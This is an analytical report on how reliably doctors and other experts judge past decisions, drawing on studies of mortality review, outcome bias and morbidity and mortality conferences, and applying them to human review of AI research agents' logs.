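If a single reviewer's reliability is *r* = 0.25, the average of 12 reviewers' scores has a reliability of R = 3 / 3.75 = 0.8. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use 0.8 as the reliability needed to decide whether a particular death was preventable.

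| Independent reviewers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of their average | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first few reviewers improve reliability the most. Going from one to three doubles it, while going from 12 to 27 adds only 0.1. At the UK figure of 0.27 for a single reviewer, a hospital would need 11 reviewers to reach 0.8, or 9 if it could fully correct for some reviewers being harsher than others.

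All of this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, because averaging can't remove an error they share. Shared error is a particular risk for a laboratory that runs one AI model 12 times on an agent's log, since the model may misread the same step every time.

### How noise produces extreme verdicts

Random errors mostly cancel in an average, but not in a count of the worst cases. UK reviewers judged the death probably or definitely preventable in 9% of their ratings, and the US figure was about the same. After removing the variation due to reviewers' severity and the residual variation, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that the average reviewer would judge less than 1% of the deaths that preventable. The UK median hardly changed, going from 10 to 11 on the 0–100 scale, but the middle half of the ratings narrowed from 3–28 to 7–18.

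An invented example shows how the effect can be so large. Suppose reviewers score how bad decisions in agent logs are, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so the variance is 100. With a reliability of 0.25, real differences between decisions account for a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5. If the laboratory counts every score of 65 or more as a serious failure, about 6.7% of single ratings will reach that mark. But only about 0.1% of the decisions are that bad, because 65 is three standard deviations of 5 above the average. When one reviewer gives a decision a 65, the best estimate of what the average reviewer would give it is 50 + 0.25 × 15, or about 54.

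The true share of preventable deaths may differ from the estimate of less than 1%, because the estimate depends on the shape that the statistical model assumes for the real differences. The model also treats all disagreement as noise, so if one reviewer noticed a fatal mistake that the others missed, it would discount that verdict just as it would a careless one.

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues have a more basic objection to counting preventable deaths this way. They think the ratings are only ordinal, so a higher rating means a more preventable death but not how much more. A death rated 60 was probably more preventable than one rated 30, but there is no evidence that it was twice as likely to be preventable, or that a rating of 50 corresponds to a real chance of 50%. To give a rating, a doctor has to imagine how the patient would have fared with ideal care, and doctors aren't very good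 at estimating a patient's chances. Extra reviewers wouldn't help, because if doctors generally overestimate how many patients ideal care would save, the average of 12 ratings will be too high as well.

They suggest asking reviewers how good the care was, and using the answers to compare hospitals or track them over time. The same advice seems sensible for research agents. An expert can probably tell that one agent gave up on its idea with less justification than another, but would find it much harder to say that the idea had a 40% chance of working if the agent had kept going.

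### Other estimates, old and new

A reliability of about 0.25 is low but not unusual. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites two surveys of earlier research. Goldman's 1992 meta-analysis found an average weighted kappa of 0.31 (weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close). Lilford and colleagues' 2007 systematic review found values from 0.32 to 0.70. Reviewers tend to agree more when they have explicit criteria.

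*Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which experienced doctors reviewed 3,400 deaths at 34 English hospital trusts. The reviewers had training, written guidance and a structured form, all of which are supposed to improve agreement. On the 486 deaths that two doctors reviewed, kappa for whether the death was avoidable was 0.45, in line with earlier studies. This estimate is rough because reviewers considered only 3.6% of all the deaths avoidable, so each set of reviews of the 486 probably contained fewer than 20 such verdicts. Hogan and colleagues say that high reliability would require five or more reviewers per record. The formula gives the same answer if kappa can stand in for *r*, since five reviewers at 0.45 would have a combined reliability of 0.80.

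More recent figures are no better. In *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, Bion, Aldridge and colleagues (2020) had 79 doctors review 4,000 admissions to 20 English trusts, and a second doctor read 800 of the records. The reliability of a single review was 0.105 for the overall quality of care and 0.026 for the number of errors. Reliability may have been low partly because most of the care was good, which left few real differences for reviewers to agree on. The patients were randomly chosen emergency admissions, most of whom survived, and reviewers thought that 81% had received best-practice care "completely" or "substantially".

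Bion and colleagues wanted to compare trusts rather than individual patients, and they averaged 50 records per trust in each comparison. Putting *k* = 50 into the formula raises the reliability for quality from 0.105 to 0.85. But the formula is for repeated reviews of the same record, and these were 50 different records. Averaging them evens out real differences between patients as well as reviewers' errors, so 0.85 would be right only if there were no real differences between patients in the same trust. Bion and colleagues avoided this problem in another calculation, which used all of the roughly 200 records per trust. They compared the spread of the trusts' results with the margins of error and estimated that about 70% of the variation between trusts was genuine. But trusts with fewer errors didn't clearly have better quality ratings (the correlation was 0.17), so it is uncertain what the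 averages measure.

Experts are about as inconsistent when they judge research. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed grant reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and they calculated that the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. Grant reviewers judge a plan rather than a log of finished work, but they face some of the same questions, such as whether a method suits the problem.

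In the Norwegian data, specialists in an application's subject disagreed with each other about 15% more than other reviewers did. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that specialists may notice more points on which informed people differ, or that funders may send them the most complicated applications.

### Agreement depends on the question and the cases

The same reviewers can be fairly reliable on one kind of case and unreliable on another. Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, had 12 reviewers make 496 reviews of 70 patients' records, rating a year of care for up to four conditions. They expected more agreement on high blood pressure and diabetes, where doctors have good evidence about what to do, than on chronic lung disease (COPD) or a mixed group of acute illnesses. *Profiling quality of care* gives the variances on its six-point scale:

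| | High blood pressure | Diabetes | COPD | Acute illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Reviewer severity | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Residual | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Record's share of the total | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Reviewers' ratings were more reliable for high blood pressure and diabetes, even though their errors were no smaller. Reviewers were further apart on the typical diabetes record than on the typical COPD record, with severity and the residual adding up to 1.03 for diabetes and 0.84 for COPD. The diabetes ratings were still more reliable because the diabetes records differed much more from one another.

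Because of these differences, a hospital would need five reviewers for diabetes and 21 for acute illness to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Hofer and colleagues think that reviewers could tell good care from bad more easily where the evidence was strong. Another possible explanation is that diabetes care varied more from patient to patient, and the ratings alone can't show which is right. If Hofer and colleagues are right, reviewers of agent logs should agree more about an agent that tested a model on the data it was trained on, which researchers agree is a mistake, than about one that gave up on an idea too early.

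Similar cases can lower reliability among grant reviewers too. Of the four funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, the Foundation Dam had the smallest disagreements between reviewers but also the lowest reliability, because its applications scored within a narrow range.

Reviewers also agree less about decisions than about results. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) compared the two in the records of 313 frail older adults at eight US sites. Pairs of geriatricians and nurse practitioners reviewed 180 of the charts. Five of the outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but none of the process measures did. Reviewers had trouble telling well-managed cases from badly managed ones, some were consistently harsher than others, and physicians and nurse practitioners had different standards.

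*Peer review of the quality of care* recommends, among other things, putting more emphasis on outcomes. That would make reviews more reliable, but by changing what reviewers assess. To determine whether an agent chose well given what it knew, reviewers have to judge its process, even though they find that harder.

A Dutch hospital's review committee was also more consistent in identifying harm than in judging whether it could have been prevented. Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, gave the committee 50 records of patients who had died, all of which it had judged some years before, without showing it the earlier verdicts. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.64 for whether there had been an adverse event, meaning harm caused by the care, and 0.32 for whether the event was potentially preventable. Of 17 events that the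 committee had first called preventable, it now called 7 not preventable.

Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition of "preventable". They counted an event as preventable if it seemed in retrospect that "certain measures" could have prevented it, so reviewers had to decide for themselves which measures were reasonable to expect. Reviewers of the TabPFN agent would likewise need some idea of how much testing a competent researcher would have done before giving up.

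Reviewers also don't always agree on whether harm occurred. In a national Dutch study, *Adverse events at the end of life of hospital patients*, two reviewers independently read about a tenth of the records. Agreement was 63.0% for the presence of an adverse event and 75.4% for its absence. If both reviewers found such events equally often, these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.38, well below the 0.64 at the single hospital. The same committee did both reviews at that hospital, which may explain some of the difference.

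### Legitimate opinion or error?

Much of this disagreement may not be error. Good doctors may weigh the risks of an operation differently, and good researchers may differ on how long to pursue an idea. The training for reviewers of the US deaths allowed for such differences, since it was meant to remove only those that came from misunderstanding the form or overlooking part of the record.

Two studies found no evidence that differences in reviewers' background or outlook explain their disagreement. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians read the same 319 short reports of patients who did badly after leaving hospital and decide whether medical care had caused each problem. One physician blamed the care in 7% of cases and another in 68%, and there was no case in which all 30 blamed it. None of the characteristics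 the study measured predicted the ratings, including years since graduation, experience of reviewing, involvement in lawsuits and attitude to patient safety. With only 30 physicians, the study could have missed a modest effect. Te (2021), in *Mortality Case Note Review Use for Hospital Care Quality Improvement*, looked at the reviewers from the project by Bion and colleagues and likewise found no significant effect of the attitudes he tested.

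Physicians differ in which cases they blame on care, as well as in how strict they are. Two of the 30 were about equally strict, blaming care in 86 and 93 cases, but they often suspected different ones. Forster and colleagues used the pattern of all the physicians' answers to estimate which problems care had really caused. By that estimate, the first physician identified 31% of those problems and wrongly blamed care for 23% of the rest, while the second identified 58% and wrongly blamed care for only 4%. This doesn't prove that the first physician was worse, because the method infers the truth from what the group tends to say. A physician who was right when most of the others were wrong would look inaccurate.

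A better test is whether reviewers agree with themselves. A doctor with a real opinion about a case should give a similar rating when rereading the record months later, after forgetting the first rating. A rating caused by a slip or a passing mood should not recur in the same way.

The UK figures show what a second reading would add. The residual there was 0.58, and it could consist mostly of stable opinions or mostly of passing error:

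| | Stable view of this case | Passing error | Correlation between one reviewer's two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly opinion | 0.43 | 0.15 | about 0.85 |
| Mostly error | 0.08 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

With one reading per reviewer, these two possibilities can't be told apart, because each rating combines the reviewer's stable view with a passing error. Recruiting more reviewers doesn't help, since their ratings combine the two in the same way. A second reading by the same reviewer helps separate them, because the stable view stays the same while the passing error changes.

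Klein and colleagues had a committee review 50 cases twice. For each review, one member studied the record and presented it to the others. The same member presented both times in 31 cases, and a different member presented the second time in 19. On whether there had been an adverse event, kappa between the two reviews was 0.61 with the same presenter and 0.66 with a different one. Members were therefore no more consistent with themselves than with each other, which suggests that the disagreements came from momentary errors. On whether the event was preventable, kappa was 0.64 with the same presenter but 0.03 with a different one, which looks much more like a stable difference of opinion.

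That last contrast is weaker than it looks, because it rests on about two dozen events and the confidence intervals overlap (0.18 to 1 and 0 to 0.55). Klein and colleagues also report raw agreement of only 57% alongside the kappa of 0.64. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement on the same cases, so at least one figure must be wrong unless they cover different cases. The committee also discussed every case, so the verdicts weren't purely those of individual doctors.

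Even a stable opinion can be a mistake. A reviewer who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for patients with kidney disease will approve of giving it to them every time. A hospital could find some of these mistakes by showing reviewers the facts they missed, as a trainer does. It could also check whether a reviewer's disagreement with colleagues follows from a principle the reviewer can state. For example, a researcher who thinks agents should always repeat a failed experiment before abandoning an idea should be stricter than colleagues whenever a log shows an agent that didn't repeat one, including in logs the researcher hasn't seen yet.

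When reviewers have the same facts but disagree for defensible reasons, reporting each rating with the reasons for it would be more useful than averaging them. If half the reviewers give a decision 2 out of 6 because the agent gave up too soon, and the other half give it 5 because the agent saved its budget for something better, the average of 3.5 matches neither group's opinion.

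## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Averaging several reviews removes only the errors that reviewers don't share. Reviewers of the same record usually all know how the case ended, and that knowledge can push their ratings in the same direction.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent written cases to 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. In one case, about a patient with abdominal pain, every doctor read the same account of the care, with a randomly assigned good ending, bad ending (a perforated appendix) or no ending. Reading the bad ending made the danger look easier to foresee, an effect called hindsight bias. Doctors who read it put the chance of a bad outcome at 32% on average, compared with 15% among those who didn't learn the outcome.

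The doctors also judged whether the care was adequate. When they weren't told the outcome, 84% said it was, compared with only 44% when they were told the outcome was bad. Rating the same care lower because of its outcome is outcome bias, but hindsight bias may explain part of the drop, because a doctor who thinks the risk was one in three has more reason to criticise the care than one who thinks it was one in seven. To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to tell every participant what the odds were.

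A reviewer who knows that the TabPFN agent's signals are useless could make either of two mistakes. They might think the agent should have seen this from the start, which is hindsight bias. They might also accept that it couldn't have known, but forgive its weak tests because it happened to be right. Viet Nguyen knew the signals don't work and gave the paper the lowest mark anyway, so reviewers can resist that leniency, though he was grading a written argument as well as a decision.

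### When an outcome is fair evidence

As Baron and Hershey argue, an outcome can be relevant to the quality of a decision only indirectly, as a sign that the decision maker may have known something the record left out.

Suppose half of all research agents check their code before an experiment. Those that check get a wrong result 10% of the time, and those that don't get one 30% of the time. If a log doesn't show whether the agent checked, and the result turns out to be wrong, the probability that it skipped the check rises from 50% to

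0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 75%

Marking the agent down somewhat is then reasonable. But if the log shows that the agent did check, the wrong result is no longer evidence of whether it was careful. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes deserve more weight when decision makers have a motive to mislead their reviewers about what they knew.

An outcome can also be fair evidence for judging the next decision. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the deck and should use it when deciding whether to draw again. Similarly, the result of an agent's first experiment is irrelevant to whether running that experiment was sensible, but the agent knows the result when it decides whether to run another. A reviewer therefore needs to see the earlier results to judge the later choices.

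Baron and Hershey accept that it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because we rarely know exactly what those people knew and severe harm is a clue to negligence. To keep blame separate, they asked their participants about the quality of the thinking rather than about who was responsible.

### Five experiments with known odds

In all five experiments, students judged decisions that differed only in outcome, and they had all the relevant information that the decision maker had.

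| Students | Decisions | Scale | Average advantage of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Medical | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 41 | Medical | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of decision |
| 40 | Gambles for money | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 29 | Medical | −30 to 30 for the decision, 0 to 100 for the doctor's competence | 2.9 and 3.4 |
| 111 | Choosing a deck of cards | Willingness to let the same person choose again | Rose after wins, fell after losses |

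The first experiment included the bypass patient. On average, the students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 when the man recovered and −0.05 when he died. Each student saw both versions at different points in the questionnaire, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and the seven who said no still rated the successes higher.

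One possible explanation is that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In the second experiment, students also rated how important various arguments were. They gave more weight to the arguments in favour after a good outcome, but only when a physician had decided on surgery. The pattern didn't appear when the patient decided or when the choice was about a test, even though the outcome still affected how students rated those decisions. Shifting attention can explain only part of the bias.

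When the decision is a gamble, readers have less reason to suspect that the story omits something. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The outcome he missed also influenced them. When he took the sure $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. This matters for trading reviews because the analyst can usually see how the alternative would have turned out.

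Students might reasonably take a patient's death as evidence of poor surgical skill. For the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey therefore stated that hospital staff carried out the procedure and that the physician who chose it had no say in who did. They also excluded the ratings of students who thought outcomes should count. The remaining students still rated decisions higher after good outcomes, and predicted that physicians whose decisions had turned out well would be more competent in future. Some of the students who defended using outcomes seemed to regard luck as a skill, including one who wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

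In the last experiment, a fellow student chose twice between an ordinary deck, half red and half black, and a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. A red card won $20. In one pair of conditions, the student tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary deck, winning both times in one condition and losing both times in the other. If every mix of colours was equally likely at the start, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of red on its next draw to 2/3, and drawing a black card lowers it to 1/3. Since the ordinary deck's chance was 1/2, switching was a mistake after a win and correct after a loss. Yet participants preferred the winner, who had made the worse decision. Thirteen became more willing to let the winner choose for them and one became less willing, while 3 became more willing to let the loser choose and 12 became less willing.

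The original bypass result came from only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a bigger gap than in 1988. Most of these participants thought that outcomes *should* count, whereas the students had said they shouldn't. Among the minority who thought outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was still about 0.6 standard deviations, though with so few people it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.1.

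### Doctors judging doctors

Professional experience doesn't remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, collected 21 cases in which a patient was injured under anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They randomly divided the versions into two sets for 112 practising anesthesiologists, who used implicit review to judge whether the care was appropriate.

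When the injury in a case summary was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When it was changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The severity of the injury made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 pairs. Some of this could be fair inference, because the reviewers had only summaries and may have taken a permanent injury as a sign that the summary left out a lapse. But both summaries in a pair described the care in the same words, and a shift of about 30 points seems large for a guess about missing details.

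Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) compared death with full recovery, whereas Caplan and colleagues compared one injury with another. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the medical education site St Emlyn's, describes their survey, in which they invited 93 clinicians to score the care in three short cases from 1 to 5. Clinicians scored the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day. They scored the care of a patient with a headache as adequate if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. For a patient with chest pain, the outcome made no clear difference. Banham-Hall and Stevens call the effect hindsight bias, but it is outcome bias as this report uses the term, because the clinicians were scoring the quality of care.

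Why would the outcome matter in some cases and not in others? *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* suggests that it depends on how clear the quality of the care is. In that 2011 experiment, 587 emergency physicians rated six cases that ran from poor care to outstanding care. In the middling cases, the outcome shifted ratings by about one step, such as from "good" to "average". The shift was smaller where the care was plainly good or plainly bad. Plaum and colleagues took their four cases from the same set and found something similar:

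| Case, with the quality the care was written to have | Called adequate after a good outcome, no outcome, bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | No significant difference | 7%, 7%, 8% |
| Abdominal pain, good | 88%, 84%, 44% | 20%, 15%, 32% |
| Trauma, below average | 43%, 31%, 9% | 32%, 32%, 44% |
| Chest pain, poor | 24%, 8%, 5% | 38%, 49%, 62% |

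The American physicians raised their ratings after a good outcome by more than they lowered them after a bad one. The Dutch results depend on how many doctors would have approved of the care without knowing the outcome. Most would have approved of the care for abdominal pain, so a bad outcome could lower approval much more than a good one could raise it. Few would have approved of the poor care for chest pain, so a bad outcome could lower approval only a little, while a good one tripled the share of doctors who approved.

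Many decisions in open-ended research are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. If an agent gives up on an idea after three failed experiments, for example, knowing the outcome could easily change a reviewer's verdict.

Reviewers often don't see their own bias because they experience it as noticing faults. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 physicians eight cases and asked which cognitive biases from a list the doctor in each case had shown. The physicians should have been good at this, since they belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. They found an average of 3.45 biases per case when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis, but only 1.75 when it implied a correct one. They also didn't agree on which biases were present, with kappas between 0 and 0.044. The cases were ambiguous by design, so reviewers might do better with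 clearer ones. Still, reviewers asked on a form whether a research agent showed "confirmation bias" are likely to list more faults for unlucky agents, and to disagree about which faults they see.

### Why agreement won't reveal the problem

A shared bias can make reviewers look more reliable. Suppose that ratings of agents' decisions have a variance of 1 when nobody knows the outcomes, and a quarter of it comes from real differences in quality. The reliability of one review is then 0.25. Now suppose the reviewers learn the outcomes, half of which are good and half bad, purely by luck. A good one raises every reviewer's rating by half a point and a bad one lowers it by half a point. This adds a variance of 0.25, and because all the reviewers react to the same outcome, the intraclass correlation counts it as a difference between records:

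(0.25 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Reliability has risen from 0.25 to 0.40, although the reviewers are no better at judging decisions. The average of 12 such reviews would have a reliability of 0.89, but only about 44% of the variation in those averages would come from the quality of the decisions, compared with 80% if the reviewers had not seen the outcomes. A laboratory that chose its review method by agreement alone would therefore show reviewers the outcomes, even though this makes the reviews a worse measure of decision quality.

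### Paying and rating people who invest for others

People still respond to luck when money is at stake. In a Tilburg laboratory, 134 students worked in pairs, one as the investor and the other as the adviser. In each of five rounds, the adviser divided the investor's 100 points between a safe asset and a risky one, which had a 1/3 chance of returning 250% and a 2/3 chance of losing everything put into it. The investor saw how much the adviser had put at risk and could then pay a reward of up to 100 points. Because the same adviser would invest again in the next round, the investor had a reason to reward good choices.

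Some investors set the adviser's reward after learning how the risky asset had done. They paid an average of 28.8 points after a success and 10.5 after a failure. Others set the reward before they knew the outcome, and they paid about 19 points either way. The investors knew the odds and could see the adviser's decision, so they had no reason to treat the outcome as evidence of the adviser's skill.

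The investors may simply have felt they should share a win. To rule this out, the same researchers asked 297 people online to imagine an adviser investing $10,000 for them, with no rewards to pay. Participants who knew the outcome rated the decision and the outcome separately. They were still more satisfied with the decision after a lucky result, and a success raised their ratings by more than a failure lowered them.

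In a final experiment, clients told their adviser how much risk they wanted. On average, they were more satisfied with an adviser who ignored the request and made money than with one who followed it and lost money. An investment firm that based bonuses on client satisfaction would therefore encourage its traders to ignore instructions when they expected a gain.

### Where the outcome mattered less

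Doctors' judgments seem to be steadier when they say what they would have done themselves. *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* (2002) describes a study in which Arthur Hartz and colleagues at the University of Iowa sent one-page summaries of malpractice cases to randomly chosen doctors in the state. In each case, the accused doctor had missed the diagnosis or failed to refer the patient to a specialist. For three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the family physicians who replied said they would have decided differently about referral.

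Hartz and colleagues also sent altered versions of two of the cases to other doctors. Changing the patient's outcome barely affected the share of doctors who would have referred the patient, while changing the symptoms affected it a lot. Because there were only three altered versions, this is much weaker evidence than the experiments that found a bias.

The question also differs from the one Caplan and colleagues asked. Doctors asked whether they would refer a patient with certain symptoms can draw on their weekly practice, where they decide without knowing what will happen to the patient. To rate a colleague's care, they must decide how far it can depart from good practice and still be acceptable, and knowing that someone was badly hurt can easily change that judgment. A doctor who would have referred the patient might still think it reasonable not to.

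Asking what someone would have done also has a weakness, because nobody can check the answer. Simon Carley, who wrote the St Emlyn's post, admits that he far too often hears about a bad outcome and thinks "I would never have done that". Hartz found that most doctors believe their colleagues practise as they do, so one doctor's answer is a poor guide to normal practice. The survey was stronger because it asked many doctors and counted their answers.

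In an American experiment, psychiatrists showed hindsight bias but no clear outcome bias. The 235 participants read about two patients whom a psychiatrist had released, one with suicidal thoughts and one with homicidal thoughts. Those who knew in advance that a suicide and a killing had followed rated the risk at release higher, but they weren't significantly more likely to say that the care fell below the accepted standard. Among general psychiatrists, those who knew the outcomes did say this more often, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference in that group.

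Evidence from actual mortality reviews is weaker. The trainee doctors who used Hutchinson and colleagues' form rated care below satisfactory about as often for patients who survived as for those who died. This is encouraging, but the outcomes weren't randomly assigned. The patients who died may have received slightly better care, for instance because they were more obviously ill, and reviewers' bias against care that ended in death could have hidden that difference. In a thesis on mortality review, Te tested cognitive biases with clinical scenarios and concluded only that they plausibly influence reviewers' judgements. Much of the variation between reviewers in his work remained unexplained.

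### Warnings and questions about the process

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers to ignore the outcome. Baron and Hershey did nearly that in their first experiment when they reminded students to evaluate "the decision itself, the quality of thinking that went into it", but the students still showed the bias. The investigators in the psychiatric experiment reminded everyone to rely only on the hospital chart, and the risk ratings still rose. Neither experiment compared people who got the reminder with people who didn't, so a reminder may help a little, but it clearly isn't enough to remove the bias.

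Hugh and Dekker (2009) reach a similar view from the legal and psychological literature in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*. They consider the known remedies relatively ineffective but still want lawyers, judges and medical experts to learn about the two biases. Choosing more senior reviewers doesn't look promising either. Banham-Hall and Stevens found no effect of seniority, Plaum and colleagues found no effect of experience, and the 2011 experiment with emergency physicians gave no sign that the bias was confined to particular people.

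Another idea is to direct reviewers' attention to the process. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, show why this can fail. They asked 62 doctors who supervise trainees to rate a trainee's reasoning in six cases on a scale from 1 to 10. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The case ended with the patient either recovering on antibiotics or getting worse because of a clot.

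The supervisors gave an average of 6.26 when the patients did well and 5.25 when they did badly. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed or failed depending on luck. Yet 97% of the points in their written feedback were about the process. After a bad outcome, they found more to criticise in the trainee's reasoning. When they scored the trainees again after writing out their reasons, the scores didn't change. Asking separate questions about the decision and the outcome didn't remove the bias in the investment experiment either.

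Knowing the outcome is a problem for structured review, which relies on process questions and written reasons to help readers check a verdict. A reviewer who knows that an agent's idea later turned out to be right can answer every question about the agent's haste with accurate criticisms that they would not have thought worth making if the idea had been wrong. Narrower questions, such as whether a trainee ordered a scan for a clot, should leave less room for this because the answer is the same whatever happened to the patient.

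### Hiding the outcome, or rating before reading on

A reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can't be influenced by it. The most direct evidence comes from the Tilburg investors who set rewards in advance. They gave practically the same rewards for decisions that later succeeded (18.7 points) as for decisions that later failed (18.9 points).

Reviewers can read the record up to the decision, write down a rating, and only then learn the outcome. If the outcome reveals something missing from the record, they can add a second rating with a reason, so that anyone can see what changed. None of these experiments had reviewers rate a decision blind, learn the outcome and rate it again, so it is uncertain how well the first rating would hold. Writing it down may help, because Baron and Hershey's students often stuck to a rating they remembered giving. The gap between ratings for good and bad outcomes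 was wider in the replication, where people had no earlier rating to remember, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers is difficult mainly because the record often reveals it. Hugh and Dekker point out how hard it is to conceal the outcome from expert witnesses. In the invented pneumonia case, a reviewer could score the first 24 hours without knowing that the man died, but the form's section on end-of-life care reveals it. If the hospital sends out only the records of patients who died, reviewers may infer the outcome even from an edited record.

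Hiding the ending therefore takes work, and it can cost evidence:

- Somebody who knows the outcome has to prepare the record, and their choice of what to remove may itself reflect it. If they write a summary instead, reviewers can no longer notice an entry that the summary omits.
- A note written after an emergency may reveal the outcome and also explain why the doctor waited. Removing it hides the decision maker's reasons, which are just what the reviewer needs.
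- Later decisions depend on earlier results, so the reviewer has to receive the record in stages and rate each decision before seeing the next stage. That is slower than reading it straight through.

An agent's log is easier to divide than a patient's chart, because it records actions and results in order and a program can cut it off at a chosen decision. The part that reviewers see may still reveal the outcome. A file created early may contain results added later, and the title of the agent's final paper can reveal which idea it dropped. One simple check is to ask reviewers, after they rate the decision, to guess how it turned out. If they guess right much more often than chance, even among decisions of similar quality, the outcome probably wasn't hidden.

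## What group discussion adds

Doctors discuss past cases mainly at the morbidity and mortality conference, a regular hospital meeting about deaths and complications. They usually know how a case ended, and often discuss it because it ended badly. Discussion may make reviews more reliable, because one doctor can point out an entry that another missed, and two who disagree can hear each other's reasons. Doctors tend to agree more afterward, but that doesn't mean they are right more often.

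### From complication to conference

According to *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Xiong, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), the American surgeon Ernest Codman was the first to record and review deaths and complications systematically, at his hospital in the early 1900s, and surgical departments began holding regular conferences to discuss such cases soon afterward. Since 1983 the US accrediting body for doctors' training programmes has required every programme to hold these conferences. In the 38 studies that Xiong and colleagues reviewed, surgical departments mostly met weekly, while medical departments mostly met monthly and discussed fewer cases, which left more time for each.

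*Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* describes how the ear, nose and throat surgeons at the University of Michigan run theirs:

1. Doctors submit every complication, every death within 90 days of surgery, and every unplanned readmission or repeat operation within 30 days. They also submit near misses, which could have harmed a patient but didn't.
2. The department's quality leaders choose cases in which care departed from accepted practice, accepted practice was unclear, or a known complication has something to teach.
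3. The trainee most closely involved presents the case in ten minutes. A template of eight slides asks for a one-sentence summary, the history, possible contributing factors, apparent causes, relevant literature and suggested actions.
4. A moderator leads five minutes of discussion. Three cases fit into the hour.
5. The department records the cases that call for a change to the system and tracks what happens next.

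In one of these cases, a patient was not getting treatment to prevent blood clots, although a doctor had ordered it. The hospital's software dropped such orders when patients moved from surgical care to a ward. Trainees had known this for years and worked around it. Within two weeks of the conference, the hospital fixed the software for all patients.

Review groups can easily neglect follow-up because there is always another case to review. Safer Care Victoria's *Systems focused Morbidity and Mortality Framework* (2024), official guidance from an Australian state, therefore includes a template for recording recommendations and monitoring whether anyone acts on them.

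### Teaching and blame

For *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies* (2015), Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues asked the directors of US training programmes what their conferences were mainly for. Of the 151 who replied, 35% said discussing bad outcomes, 31% said finding errors in the system, and 17% said finding errors in doctors' thinking. A conference can serve any of these purposes without grading the doctor who presents the case.

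One of the Michigan department's guiding principles is that "it is the process, not the individual, who failed". This encourages people to talk, and Xiong and colleagues report that staff and trainees participated more in conferences as blame decreased. But a department that assumes the process failed can't use the discussion to learn which doctors make poor decisions. If it tried, presenters would have a reason to leave out whatever made them look bad.

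The result can also depend heavily on how a group defines system error. Edbril and Lagasse (1999), in *Relationship between Malpractice Litigation and Human Errors*, describe an anesthesiology department whose roughly 60 doctors met monthly to agree on the causes of bad outcomes. The group classified every bad outcome as either a human error or a system error. A headache after a correctly performed spinal anesthetic counted as a system error, and so did another department's mistake if the anesthesia staff couldn't have controlled it. Over three years, the group found system errors in 644 of 734 cases (88%) and human errors in 90. It would have found far fewer system errors if it hadn't counted unavoidable complications as errors.

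Calling a bug in a research agent's scoring code a system error would likewise leave open whether the agent should have found it.

### Cases that never reach the conference

Safer Care Victoria notes that conferences have traditionally reviewed cases that ended in harm or death. Some departments also review rare or instructive cases. Either way, the cases reviewed are a poor guide to how well doctors make decisions.

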